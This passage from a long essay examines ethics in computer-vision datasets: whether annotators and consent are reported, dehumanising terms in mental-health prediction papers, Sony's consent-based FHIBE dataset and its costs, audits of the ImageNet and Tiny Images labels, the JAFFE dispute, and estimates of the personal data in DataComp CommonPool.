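| No information on pay | 62.5% | 36.7% |
| Annotators' age reported | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Annotators' gender reported | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Annotators' education reported | 22.2% | 47.0% |

Some of the improvement in reporting pay comes from authors who labelled the data themselves, whom the form records as unpaid. Even so, the share of tasks with paid annotators rose from 28.5% to 48%. Reporting pay probably became normal, since researchers seem unlikely to have become so much more concerned about it within a few years. If so, convention also explains some of the earlier omissions. Papers still rarely report annotators' age and gender, and those on subjective matters such as hate speech, where an annotator's background matters most, were not better documented overall.

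*TEDI* (2025), by Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues including Scheuerman, is the closest to the original study in subject. By coincidence it also examined 114 datasets, but these contain human voices, many of them taken from video. The scoring was generous. For instance, a dataset counted as covering consent if its makers recorded any one of nine facts about it. Even so, makers who had scraped their data from the web recorded almost nothing about consent or privacy. Those who had recruited people directly or through a crowdsourcing platform recorded more, and just over half of the crowdsourced datasets came with some information on whether participants were paid.

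A team that recruits speakers has to tell them something and agree on terms, which gives it something to report, while a team that downloads videos can finish without dealing with anyone. This suggests that the omissions come partly from how the data was collected, not only from the makers' attitudes. Scraping is still a choice, though, and the plastic-surgery team made it to avoid asking permission.

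In the two newer studies, Hutiri and colleagues treat "no" as an absence of information, not proof that something did not happen, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues likewise warn that an unreported practice may still have taken place. For example, *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of papers on hate-speech datasets, found 14 papers whose authors reported approval by, or exemption from, an ethics board, and another 27 whose authors discussed ethical matters without saying whether a board had reviewed the work.

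### How much depends on the readers

Scheuerman coded most of the datasets, and each of the three researchers checked five random entries by each of the others and discussed any differences. They also ran software checks for contradictory entries. They did not calculate how often two of them would fill in the form the same way after reading a paper independently. They argue that the variables required an understanding of how datasets are made, so individual entries would be open to dispute.

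This is probably good enough for judging whether a paper contains a web address, but it is less reassuring for the privacy count. The five datasets said to mention privacy "in any capacity" do not include M3 or the plastic-surgery database, though the makers of both wrote about privacy concerns in the sentences quoted above. Presumably the team counted only makers who tried to protect privacy. That rule is sensible, but another reader could have counted seven, though the rate would still be low.

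Birhane and colleagues did measure agreement, on 40% of their papers. Pairs of readers agreed 87% of the time about which values a sentence expressed. That figure sounds better than it is, because most sentences don't express most values. Two people who each marked a random 5% of sentences would agree on about 90% of them. Researchers therefore often use a statistic called kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

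kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Birhane and colleagues obtained 0.45 for the values present in each paper, which they call moderate, 0.60 for how far authors discussed society's needs, and 0.79 for how far they discussed possible harms. Readers agreed more on whether authors had discussed a particular subject than on which values they had expressed. The four trade-offs rely most on the thematic part of Scheuerman and colleagues' study, which also required judgements about which values authors had expressed.

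Software could apply the same rule to every paper. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) takes this approach, though abstracts leave authors even less room than papers do. Birhane and colleagues found that the automatic methods they tried favoured values that were easy to spot and missed subtler ones.

Readers could agree with one another and still misunderstand the dataset makers. Scheuerman and colleagues acknowledge that computer vision researchers might describe their own values differently, and that critics may see this as a weakness. They consider it a strength because they have stated their own position openly. The three have backgrounds in human-computer interaction, machine learning and sociology, and did the work while at Google.

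The disclosure is useful, but it does not do all that Scheuerman and colleagues want, because it shows which way their interpretation might lean but not whether it does. It helps explain why they faulted dataset makers on care, context and positionality, which are established values in social computing, a field they draw on heavily. A vision researcher reading the same papers might have put openness first. Makers often wrote that they wanted to share their data and let others reproduce results, and the team found a website for 97 of the 114 publications. The team reports this wish to share in its findings but does not include it among the four trade-offs, where data sharing comes up mainly as something that makers neglected to maintain.

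Anderson's distinction between a selective design and a rigged one applies here. The counts could have come out differently, and for CAFE they did. It is harder to say what would have counted against "efficiency over care", because the team could treat both a boast about low costs and a missing sentence about pay as evidence for it. The datasets' makers could have objected if anyone had asked them. Scheuerman and colleagues could also have asked vision researchers to find themes in a set of papers, without showing them the four headings, and compared the results with their own.

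### Following papers into patents

Another approach is to study how others use published research, which does not depend on what its authors chose to mention. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues examined more than 19,000 papers from a major computer vision conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cited them, according to a Springer Nature press release on Scimex, *Big Brother IS watching you!* The number of papers that contributed to surveillance-related patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. In a random subset of 100 papers and patents, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people.

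The rise is in the number of papers, not their share, and part of it would be expected in any growing field. "Data about people" is also a wide category, which seems to include both software that helps cars avoid pedestrians and software that tracks them. But published work may understate how much surveillance research is done. *Surveillance in the CV Literature*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the literature leaves out classified research and work that companies don't publish.

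As the 90% figure indicates, the authors who rarely mentioned privacy or ethics boards were mostly working on images of people. This can be hard to see in their papers because "object detection" is the usual term for finding anything in an image, including a person. In 404 Media's *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, Myra Cheng, one of the study's authors, said the usage was "dehumanizing people quite literally". It also made papers about people harder to count. A search for words such as "person" could miss a paper that mentioned only objects, which is partly why the team read its sample of 100 by hand.

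## How people become data: language, consent and tracing

"Dehumanizing", Cheng's word for calling people objects, has a fairly exact meaning in psychology. Nick Haslam's *Dehumanization* (2006) distinguished two forms: denying someone the qualities that separate humans from animals, which makes them seem like an animal, and denying them the qualities that belong to human nature, which makes them seem like an object or a machine. In-Mind's *Human, or Less than Human?* gives politeness as an example of a quality that is unique to humans but not part of human nature, and curiosity as an example of the reverse. On this account, treating someone as if they had no manners likens them to an animal, and treating them as if they had no curiosity likens them to a robot.

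Haslam thought that dehumanisation was an everyday occurrence that came from ordinary ways of thinking about other people and did not require hatred or conflict. If so, researchers could dehumanise people they want to help.

### People in the introduction, samples in the methods

Chancellor, Baumer and De Choudhury (2019), in *Who is the "Human" in Human-Centered Machine Learning*, examined research that predicts mental health from social media. A typical project collects posts, labels their writers as depressed or not depressed, and trains a model to tell the two groups apart. Chancellor and colleagues searched 41 conferences and journals for papers from 2008 to 2017 and found 4,420 that matched their keywords. After screening, they kept 44 papers that made predictions about individuals, then found another 11 through those papers' references.

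Chancellor read all 55 papers and marked every term for the people whose data the researchers used or who might benefit from the work, 164 terms in all. The team then grouped the terms that appeared in more than one paper into five "discourses", or ways of speaking.

| Way of speaking | Common terms, with the number of papers that used each |
|---|---|
| Disorder or patient | patient (17), depression (10), sufferer (9) |
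| Social media | user (55), post (25), account (14) |
| Scientific | population (29), control (21), participant (16) |
| Data or machine learning | data (31), sample (25), class (16) |
| Person | people or person (47), individual (40), woman (7) |

Every paper used at least three of these, and 46 of the 55 used four or five. This mixing is partly to be expected, because anyone who trains a model to detect depression on Twitter will need words for the illness, the website and the data, and will probably mention people somewhere. The place where each word appears in a paper is more revealing.

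In the introduction to a paper on eating disorders, the researchers wrote that they "sample individuals who self-identify" as having one, and hoped to guide treatment for individuals as well as large groups. In the methods, they called the same individuals "users" and parts of a "sample" or "dataset". Chancellor and colleagues often found that authors wrote about people and individuals when explaining who would benefit, but changed to technical terms when describing what they had done. One team described its work as "harvesting social media data". Sometimes the change came within a sentence, as when another team wanted to distinguish "users with schizophrenia from healthy controls". This wording described people with the illness as a website's customers and people without it as a scientific comparison group.

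Chancellor and colleagues say that such language may inadvertently risk dehumanising people. They do not believe the researchers intend this, because the papers' introductions show a wish to help patients. Two of the three had papers of their own among the 55, and they call themselves "critical insiders". They fault one of Chancellor's papers for using "user population" to mean only some of a site's users, and for calling people with anorexia "she" throughout, although about a third of people with eating disorders are male. One of their few examples of consistent language is a paper by De Choudhury, which calls new mothers "mothers" even in its results.

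### The objection from statistics

Statistics always abstracts from individuals. A cancer registry reduces each patient to a diagnosis and some dates, and doctors can learn from it because it leaves out almost everything else about the patient. Chancellor and colleagues accept that abstraction is necessary. But they also rely on Haslam's description of dehumanisation as an "abstract and deindividuated view of others", combined with a tendency to explain behaviour by causes instead of intentions. Taken literally, this would cover nearly all epidemiology, including cancer registries, so it does little to distinguish good research from bad.

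Researchers can call people a "sample" without denying that they have feelings. Abstraction can even protect those people, because a table of averages exposes nobody, whereas a reader might be able to use a search engine to find who wrote a quoted post.

This is a good reply to complaints about the word "sample", but it does not excuse terms that are wrong. "Patient" implies that someone is receiving care. None of the 55 teams recruited people through clinics, yet 17 papers used the word, including one about the people who wrote 200 Japanese blogs. "Control" implies that researchers have checked that someone does not have the condition, but many teams picked users of the site at random. If 10% of a site's users were depressed, 1,000 such controls would include about 100 depressed people, all labelled healthy in the model's training data. A careful reviewer could object to these errors without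 any theory of dehumanisation.

These models also differ from ordinary statistics, such as the average age of a town, because in all 55 papers they made predictions about individuals. In one paper, the researchers built a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no rules, whose first rule labelled people as non-suicidal if their rate of achievement-related words was above 1.46. A clinic that relied on this rule might overlook someone in danger who often wrote about work. Many other teams judged a person from a single post, but Chancellor and colleagues found none that had shown how one moment of distress indicates urgent risk or a lasting disorder.

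The evidence that language affects how researchers treat people is much weaker. Chancellor and colleagues noticed that authors who used terms consistently also wrote more about data collection, ethics approval, privacy and possible harms. They give no counts for this, and only a few papers were consistent. Even if the pattern is real, careful authors may be careful about both. A more informative experiment would be to give researchers the same posts, described to a randomly chosen half as people's words and to the other half as data points, and ask whether they would seek consent or publish quotations. Without such a test, I would treat a sudden change of vocabulary as a hint about where authors stopped thinking about the people involved, not as the cause of any harm.

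Chancellor and colleagues ask authors to define their terms and keep technical ones within the methods section. They do not want a list of approved words, because they think it would turn a difficult subject into a checklist. They also want researchers to involve the people whose posts they study, which is hard to arrange when those people do not know that anyone has collected their data.

### How often makers ask

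Scheuerman, who led the study of image-dataset papers, later worked with a different team on *From Human to Data to Dataset* (Scheuerman, Weathington and colleagues, 2023). They studied 125 computer vision datasets that contained people and came from public data. They counted data as public if it came from the web, public records, places such as streets and campuses, or an earlier dataset of this kind.

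Ordinary people, as opposed to celebrities or public figures, appeared in 101 of the 125 datasets (80.8%). Two teams mentioned consent. One had permission from 50 Facebook users, though it is unclear whether it also asked the friends whose data it included. The other asked the photographers who owned the pictures, who were not necessarily the people in them. Three teams provided a way to have a picture removed, but two addressed the offer to copyright owners. Only the team behind Celeb-DF, a collection of celebrity videos, invited the people shown to get in touch.

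Some dataset makers argued that they did not need people's consent. One team took photographs from Hot-or-Not, a site where strangers rate one another's looks, and wrote that its users "waive their privacy expectations". The plastic-surgery team from the previous section also pointed out that people had uploaded their pictures voluntarily. Scheuerman and colleagues doubt that everyone on Hot-or-Not had uploaded their own photograph. Even those who had were agreeing to let strangers rate their looks, which is quite different from agreeing to help train software.

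Scheuerman and colleagues found that the makers of 1.6% of the datasets they studied asked for consent, but this rate can't be generalized to all image datasets. The team started with a list of 2,227 datasets and studied 125, of which it chose 37 deliberately. Those 37 were the ten most cited that used public data, 22 from the earlier study, and five from exposing.ai, a website where people can check whether certain datasets include their Flickr photographs. The team drew the other 88 at random but did not report results for them separately. The rate among those 88 would be 2.3% if they included both datasets with consent, and zero if they included neither.

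The restriction to public data probably matters more, because it excluded makers who recruit volunteers, as the CAFE team recruited children through their parents. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) covers 27 datasets that researchers had used to check whether models work equally well for different groups. The makers of some had recruited people, and four of the 27, or 15%, mentioned consent. These 27 are not a random sample either. The 125 datasets do show that makers who take pictures of people from public sources hardly ever report asking for their consent.

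### One photograph

Scheuerman and colleagues imagine an events photographer called Jordan, who uploads pictures to the photo-sharing site Flickr. Suppose one of them shows a wedding guest, and Jordan publishes it under a Creative Commons licence, which lets other people reuse a work on certain conditions. As the copyright owner, Jordan can choose the licence. The guest has no say and may not know the photograph is online.

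Three real datasets show what could happen next. YFCC100M contains 100 million Flickr items with Creative Commons licences, and its makers intended it for recognising objects. They could have included the wedding picture without telling Jordan or the guest. A team at the University of Washington then used YFCC100M to build MegaFace, a test for face-recognition software. The team ran a face detector over the images and dropped accounts with only a few pictures, because it wanted several photographs of the same person. An events photographer's account is the kind it would have kept. Other researchers used MegaFace to build DiveFace, for recognising faces across ethnic groups. Engineers would now be using the guest's wedding picture to help identify strangers.

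The guest would struggle to find any of this out. The search on exposing.ai uses Flickr usernames, so the guest would have to know Jordan's. It would also be hard to learn who has copies, because anyone could download 75 of the 125 datasets without filling in a form, which left no record of who had them. Another 33 required users to accept an agreement first, but Scheuerman and colleagues found no published list of those users.

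Suppose the guest finds out anyway and asks Jordan to delete the picture from Flickr. This would help a little if the dataset's makers had published only links to the images. One team trying to reuse PubFig, a face dataset made of links, couldn't get many of the pictures because people had taken them down. But deleting the original doesn't remove copies that researchers have already downloaded. Jordan might have a legal claim against somebody who broke the licence, but the guest could not make that claim, because copyright protects the owner of a picture and not the person in it.

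Dataset licences rarely help the people whose data is used, because makers mostly wrote them to protect themselves. The licences prohibited commercial use in 48 of the 125 cases and disclaimed legal liability in 16. They prohibited uses that would violate people's privacy or similar ethical limits in only three. Even good terms may be lost when a dataset is reused. Of the 22 datasets that reused earlier ones, only three came with any discussion of the earlier licence.

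The University of Washington team withdrew MegaFace in June 2020. Journalists had criticised the dataset the year before over licence violations and its use in surveillance, but the team cited the cost of running the servers. DiveFace's makers responded by directing their users to the same images in YFCC100M, so people could still get the guest's picture.

It also would not change models that companies had already trained, because deleting a picture does not reverse its effect on a model's numbers. The only sure way to remove that effect is to retrain the model without the picture, which companies have little reason to pay for.

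### After a dataset is withdrawn

Five of the 125 datasets had disappeared in this way. MS-Celeb-1M was a Microsoft collection of faces whose makers defined "celebrity" loosely enough to include journalists and activists. DukeMTMC was video of students walking across a campus, and its makers had broken the terms their university's ethics board had approved. Both had turned up in Chinese surveillance programmes aimed at Uyghurs. In June 2019 their makers took them down without announcement, so people who already had copies might not have known the datasets had been withdrawn.

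According to Google Scholar, 239 papers cited MS-Celeb-1M in 2019, 337 in 2020 and 394 in 2021. For DukeMTMC, the numbers were 337, 405 and 552. These figures do not show how many researchers kept using the data, because some may have cited a dataset only to criticise it, and others had probably finished their experiments before the withdrawal. Scheuerman and colleagues acknowledge that somebody would have to read the papers to find out.

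In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan traced three datasets of faces and people through nearly 1,000 papers that cited them. Scheuerman and colleagues draw on this work to report that MS-Celeb-1M persisted in other datasets and models, that people could still download it from third parties, and that a derived dataset does not necessarily keep the original's licence terms.

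As their title indicates, Peng and colleagues want somebody to look after datasets after their release. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* discusses one version of this idea, an independent organisation that would oversee how people use a dataset for as long as it exists. Such an organisation would be hard to fund, and universities, which mostly reward new results, would be hard to persuade to reward the work. That seems right to me, and a dataset's original makers would face the same problems. MegaFace's makers, for example, stopped paying for their servers once software had done well enough on their test.

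### A dataset built on consent

Researchers at Sony AI have tried asking people before using their data. In *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation*, Andrews, Zhao and colleagues (2023) argue that people should receive enough information to decide, in language they understand, and should be free from pressure. They should also be able to change their minds later.

Andrews and colleagues argue that a Creative Commons licence, which dataset makers often treat as consent, gives up only some of the photographer's rights. It does not give up the wedding guest's rights over their own face under privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The researchers also call it hollow to offer removal to people who never knew they were in a dataset. Their example is FFHQ, a collection of faces whose makers let people opt out but had not asked them to opt in.

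Many of the same researchers then built the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), published in *Nature* in November 2025. It has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. It is meant to test whether vision models work equally well for different people, for example whether they detect older faces as reliably as younger ones.

For Sony's FHIBE dataset, companies hired by Sony recruited people to submit photographs of themselves. Everyone who appeared as a subject had to sign a consent form. Sony required the recruiters to warn people about risks such as deepfakes, and told them not to pay participants for bringing in friends, in case the friends felt pressured. The team used an image-generating model to paint over strangers in the background, then checked the results by hand.

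The recruiters had to pay at least the local minimum wage, based on how long each task should take. The median payment to the people pictured was 12 times that minimum. Those people provided most of the descriptions themselves, including their age, ancestry and pronouns, so no annotator had to guess these from a face.

Sony excluded people living in mainland China, in countries under US sanctions, and in California, Illinois, Texas and Washington from taking part, according to *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025). Laws on biometric data are probably why it excluded the four states, since Andrews and colleagues single out the same four in their advice on automated face detection. If so, some of the people with the strongest legal control over images of their faces could not volunteer them. Participants also had to pass a short English test, which is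 understandable when the consent form is in English but awkward for a dataset meant to represent the world.

People can withdraw at any time and keep their payment. Sony has to process a request within 30 days. It confirms who is asking, removes the pictures, releases a new version and emails everyone who downloaded the old one, telling them to delete it. Sony can contact them because it records who downloads the dataset and why, which hardly any of the dataset makers in Scheuerman and colleagues' sample seem to have done.

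Sony still depends on users to delete their copies and does not monitor how they use the copies. Participants also had to accept that withdrawing would not affect papers or software others had already produced from their pictures. FHIBE therefore mostly solves the guest's lack of awareness but only partly solves the lack of control.

### What it cost

Xiang and colleagues paid for 28,703 images to end up with 10,318. The largest losses were as follows.

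| Stage | Images |
|---|---|
| Collected by the recruiters | 28,703 |
| Removed for poor quality or not meeting the specification | 6,868 |
| Removed for problems with consent or copyright forms | 5,855 |
| Removed on suspicion that someone had submitted another person's picture | 3,848 |
| Released | 10,318 |

Smaller checks presumably account for the rest, along with the random thinning of overrepresented groups that Hutiri and Hoag describe.

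Sony meant well by paying people for photographs, but the payments may have encouraged the suspicious pictures by giving people a reason to submit photographs of somebody else. The recruiters offered more for older people, who were harder to find, and the pictures that the team removed were more likely to show older people. Xiang and colleagues admit that they can only speculate about motives.

After removing these pictures, the team searched online for 400 of the remaining 2,017 people, found 14 of them (3.5%), and removed those too. If the rate was the same among the roughly 1,600 people it did not check this way, the same search would have found about 56 more. Some of them may have put their own pictures on the web before submitting them, and the search would have missed pictures that are not publicly visible. But it is quite possible that, despite the paperwork, a few dozen people are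 in FHIBE without having agreed to it.

Collecting the images cost about $308,500, or $10.75 each. Checking, legal work and the website cost about $450,000 more. The total comes to about $74 per released image, not counting the time of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project. By comparison, GeoDE, a dataset of 61,940 pictures of objects with no personal information, cost $1.08 per image.

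FHIBE's pictures are also less varied than those on the web. The people in them tend to stand close to the camera and in the middle of the frame. Xiang and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score, which is higher when a set contains more images that differ from one another. FHIBE scored 70, compared with 86 for COCO and 151 for MIAP, two datasets scraped from the web. Two earlier datasets with consent scored 29 and 42, so FHIBE narrows the gap considerably. Still, many models did better on FHIBE than on scraped test sets, which suggests that its pictures are somewhat easier and that a good score may overstate how well a model would do on a crowded street.

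These costs are manageable for a test set, which can be small, but training sets can be much larger. At $10.75 an image, 100 million images would cost more than $1 billion. The price would probably fall with experience, but Andrews and colleagues concede that their recommendations may not extend to training sets with billions of images. They suggest that institutions could share the expense, and that funders could move money away from methods that need so much data.

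Sony also prohibits training models on FHIBE, except for tools that detect or reduce bias. A company could therefore train a face detector on millions of scraped photographs, including the wedding guest's, and then test it for bias on pictures of 1,981 people who consented and were paid.

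## Audits of collections and of the filters that shape them

Sony's team knew what was in FHIBE because it had paid for the pictures and checked them. Teams that download millions of images usually know much less about their contents, and outsiders are often the first to look closely. Auditing a dataset means opening the files and counting what is there, such as how many pictures carry an insulting label. An audit should also trace each finding to a choice the makers could have made differently, but auditors tend to do this less well than the counting.

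### How ImageNet came to label people

ImageNet takes its categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words with their synonyms and arranges the groups in a tree, so that "chair" comes under "seat" and "seat" under "furniture". *Lines of Sight* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020) recounts that the linguist Christiane Fellbaum introduced the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li to WordNet after Li joined Princeton in 2007. Fellbaum's team had wanted to attach one picture to every word, but the task was too big. Li took over that project's name and collected hundreds of pictures for many of the nouns.

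Li's team entered the nouns into image search engines and downloaded the results. Search engines of the time were only about 10% accurate, according to *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), so the team hired more than 50,000 workers on Mechanical Turk to check the pictures. Each worker saw a noun, its definition and a set of candidate pictures, and clicked on the ones that matched. Pictures that enough workers had clicked went into the dataset, which grew to 14 million images in 21,841 categories.

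Of these categories, 2,832 described people. The team had tried to keep insults out by dropping any category whose WordNet definition contained a warning such as "offensive" or "slur". This rule caught only the insults that WordNet's editors had marked, and it missed words that are cruel mainly when applied to a stranger's photograph.

In *Excavating AI* (2019), the media scholar Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen examine ImageNet's "person" categories. They describe a child in sunglasses labelled "failure, loser", a pregnant woman asleep on a plane labelled "snob", and a young woman on a beach towel labelled "kleptomaniac". ImageNet also had separate categories for assistant professors and associate professors, although a person's face doesn't show their academic rank.

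The kleptomaniac label came from a decision to illustrate every noun. Probably no one on Li's team believed that photographs reveal kleptomania. Yang and colleagues, who include Li, suggest how the label passed the checks. Workers tend to answer yes when asked whether a picture shows a given thing, and with so many candidates, a few pictures will pass by chance. Search engines also return the most distinctive pictures for a word. A search for "Bahamian" mostly found people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions. Workers agreed on those pictures because of the costume.

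Crawford and Paglen also trained a model on the "person" categories alone and put it on a website, ImageNet Roulette, where visitors could upload photographs of themselves. Hanna and colleagues report that it labeled a *Guardian* journalist with an ethnic slur. The website showed what a model trained on these labels could produce. It was weaker evidence about ordinary models, because most researchers used only the 1,000 categories from ImageNet's annual competition. Only three of those describe people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.

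### The makers' own review

ImageNet's makers had begun reviewing it before Crawford and Paglen's exhibition of training images opened in Milan in September 2019. In their announcement that month, Yang and colleagues said the project had begun in September 2018 and that they had disabled downloads of the full dataset in January 2019. The publicity may still have affected when they announced the review.

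Twelve graduate students from four countries sorted the 2,832 categories. They marked a category as offensive if it was insulting regardless of context, and as sensitive if it could offend when misapplied. They were instructed to mark a category "if you can think of any reason why it would be bad" to include it. The Art Newspaper (2019) reports 438 offensive and 1,155 sensitive categories.

Mechanical Turk workers then rated the remaining categories from 1 to 5 for how easily each word brings a picture to mind. Yang and colleagues recommended against training models on categories with an average below 4.

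| Stage | Person categories left | Images left |
|---|---|---|
| Before the review | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| After removing offensive and sensitive categories | 1,239 | 577,244 |
| After also removing categories that are hard to picture | 158 | 133,697 |

Under the instructions given to the students, a needless deletion was much less serious than a missed insult. That seems reasonable for a dataset that people mostly use to recognise objects. But the instructions' examples of sensitive labels included "Woman", "Asian", "Christian" and "Transgender", and protecting people from a label also meant removing the pictures of them filed under it. Yang and colleagues counted skin colour, gender and age only in the categories that survived, so their figures cannot show whether the removals changed who appears in ImageNet. In the 139 surviving categories with at least 100 images, an average of 6.2% of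 images showed someone with dark skin, but the share for "rapper" was 66.4%.

Yang and colleagues point out oddities in the ratings of how easy each word is to picture. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5, probably because raters thought of a particular daughter, although nothing in a photograph shows that a woman is one. "Cotter", a Scottish peasant, scored 1.7, while "peasant" scored 3.36, so the ratings partly measured the raters' vocabulary.

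The team also trained a model to tell 143 of the categories apart. Its accuracy was 63.8% on categories that were easy to picture and 53.0% on the others. The raters found "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, hard to picture, but the model scored 89% on it because the search engines had supplied pictures of ancient objects and the workers had accepted them. A model can therefore score high on a benchmark by learning the dataset makers' mistake.

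According to ImageNet (2021), the team removed 2,702 person categories from the full dataset in March 2021, leaving 130. The paper's figures imply 28 fewer removals. The 1,000 competition categories did not change, so the removals made no difference to most of ImageNet's users.

In a statement quoted by The Art Newspaper, Crawford and Paglen welcomed the plan but doubted that "technical de-biasing" would resolve the deeper problems. They argue in their essay that collecting and labelling images is political in itself, and that deleting offensive terms is no easy fix. Yang and colleagues partly agree. They warn that a "safe" category only has an inoffensive name, and that applying it to someone from a picture may still be impossible or unethical. But they also give the example of recognising swimmers to keep them safe. "Swimmer" is harder to object to than "kleptomaniac", because swimming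 is visible and the label helps the person who receives it. Crawford and Paglen's general argument does little to distinguish the two labels, while the makers at least try to do so with their crude tests.

### A dataset too large to check

WordNet also supplied the labels for 80 Million Tiny Images, which researchers at MIT and New York University introduced in 2006. They searched the web for WordNet's nouns and shrank the resulting images to 32 by 32 pixels, about the size of an icon. Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large image datasets*, list the collection as having 79 million images, 76,000 categories and no images of people who had given consent.

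An investigation of the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset found categories named after racist and misogynistic slurs. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reports that nearly 2,000 images were labeled with a slur for Black people, and that other labels included "child molester". The dataset also contained photographs taken up women's skirts without their consent.

The makers withdrew the dataset within days of a journalist's enquiry in the summer of 2020, apologised, and asked people to delete their copies. In the statement quoted by The Next Web (2020), they blamed an automated procedure that relied on nouns from WordNet. They also said the images were too numerous and too small for people to inspect reliably. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) notes that the dataset's size, its main advantage, thus became the reason nobody could repair it.

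The evidence that these labels came from the choice of dictionary is fairly strong. Two teams used the same dictionary and got the same kind of label, though one had paid people to check its pictures. Checking whether a picture matches a word does not catch words that should not be labels.

Crawford and Paglen complain, however, that when a dataset is withdrawn, researchers can no longer trace the faults of models trained on it. Some pictures from Tiny Images do survive in CIFAR-10, a benchmark that gives them new labels.

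### A complaint about the auditors

Crawford and Paglen's essay also discusses JAFFE, a set of about 200 photographs of ten Japanese women making facial expressions such as fear or surprise. They wrote that the dataset was meant to help machine-learning systems recognise emotions, and that it assumed a fixed relationship between a woman's expression and what she really felt.

Michael Lyons, who made JAFFE with two colleagues, says in *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020) that this is wrong. He explains that they took the photographs in 1996 to study how people perceive expressions. The paper that introduced JAFFE trained no model and reported no recognition rates. The team described the expressions as posed and never claimed that they showed real emotions. Other researchers later made JAFFE a common benchmark for software that classifies expressions.

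Lyons's main complaint is that Crawford and Paglen inferred what JAFFE's makers intended from what others did with the data. But Crawford and Paglen's doubts about reading emotions from faces still apply to the later researchers who trained classifiers on JAFFE. Lyons also doubts that many of those engineers had thought much about the psychology of emotion. He objects to calling everything a "training set" because the term hides the difference between photographs that researchers took with permission and photographs that they scraped. The mistake about JAFFE does not affect the findings about ImageNet, whose labels anyone can read.

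His other complaint concerns consent. The women had agreed to the use of their photographs in non-commercial scientific research. But Crawford and Paglen exhibited more than 100 of them in Milan, and showed them again as looping animations at a Prada fashion event in a Paris restaurant. One photograph was the icon of the essay's website, so it appeared whenever someone shared the link. Visitors' pictures of the exhibits spread on social media. Lyons found a recognisable picture of one of the women, by then a successful professional, on sale at Getty Images, and it took him several days to have it removed.

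Crawford told an interviewer that people who saw their own face in the exhibition could have it taken down. This offer has the same weakness as the removal offers from some makers of scraped datasets. The inconsistency is hard to justify, because Crawford and Paglen's essay criticises IBM for using pictures of "unsuspecting people".

The replies have been thin. According to Lyons, the Prada foundation wrote in August 2020 that the exhibition counted as non-commercial scientific research, although it sold tickets and a catalogue. Lyons (2021), in *Indiscretions of a Contemporary Artist*, says that Paglen responded on Twitter in September 2021 by calling Lyons a harasser and a phrenologist and accusing him of trying to shut down criticism of training data. Lyons is not a neutral source, since he also published a further rebuttal, *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated* (2021), and asked the publisher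 of *AI & Society* to act when the journal reprinted the essay.

The journal's correction to Crawford and Paglen's essay (2021) is better evidence. The editor removed a figure because of "copyright and consent concerns", along with the sentence about JAFFE's intended purpose. The correction does not say that the sentence was false, but it is hard to see why else the editor would have removed it.

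### Estimating what is in 12.8 billion pictures

ImageNet is small by current standards. LAION-5B, released in 2022, is a table of about five billion links to web images, each paired with its accompanying text. Developers trained image generators such as Stable Diffusion on parts of it. In December 2023 the dataset's makers took it down after an audit by the researcher David Thiel found links to child sexual abuse material. They released a version without the links he had detected in August 2024.

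DataComp CommonPool followed in 2023 with 12.8 billion images, many of them probably also in LAION-5B. Its makers started from copies of the web that Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, made between 2014 and 2022. They downloaded 16.8 billion images, then removed duplicates and anything their software flagged as sexual or toxic. They warned that the result very probably contained sensitive data, and added a tool that blurs faces when someone downloads the images.

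In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) used a random sample of 12.8 million pictures, or 0.1%, because nobody can look through all 12.8 billion. About a fifth of the links no longer worked. The researchers used software to read text in the images and to flag possible personal information in both images and captions, then checked the flagged items themselves because many were false alarms.

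They found credit cards with their security codes, passports, driving licences and a US social security number. One picture showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the caption. They also found 142 items that gave someone's full name with their religion, race or sexual orientation. Many of these came from news articles, so some of the people had probably agreed to appear in a newspaper.

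Hong and colleagues' count of résumés shows how auditors estimate totals. They searched a sample of one-thousandth of the dataset for words such as "curriculum vitae" and found 3,634 images that still downloaded. Of these, 805 were legible and did not obviously belong to an invented person. They then looked for each person online and counted a résumé only if it shared at least three details with a public profile or news report, which left 168. Multiplying by 1,000 gives a best estimate of 168,000 for the whole dataset.

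Another random sample would have contained a slightly different number of résumés. For rare items, the typical variation is about the square root of the count, here about 13. Allowing for roughly twice that in either direction gives a 95% range of about 143,000 to 193,000 for the total. Hong and colleagues give a wider range, 136,000 to 200,000, because they calculated several ranges at once and wanted to limit the chance that any of them was wrong. They report the lower end, "at least 136,000". Even that figure is probably too low for résumés in general, since the search mostly found English ones and many people have no public profile.

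The estimate for faces is larger and less certain. CommonPool's makers used a free face detector, SCRFD, which did worse than Amazon's commercial product, Rekognition, in their own comparison. Hong and colleagues ran Rekognition on 100,000 random items and found 1,445 pictures in which Rekognition detected a face and SCRFD did not. They confirmed real human faces in 854 of these by hand. Scaled up to CommonPool's 12.8 billion items, this gives about 109 million pictures with faces that the tool does not blur (range 100 to 119 million).

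Rekognition can only process pictures that download. If all 100,000 came from working links, the number of missed faces that someone could have downloaded in April 2025 would be nearer 86 million. Most of the missed faces were also smaller than 20 by 20 pixels, too small to identify most people from the face alone. But Rekognition misses faces too, so the estimate could be low. The finding that the makers' main privacy protection routinely fails matters more than the exact total.

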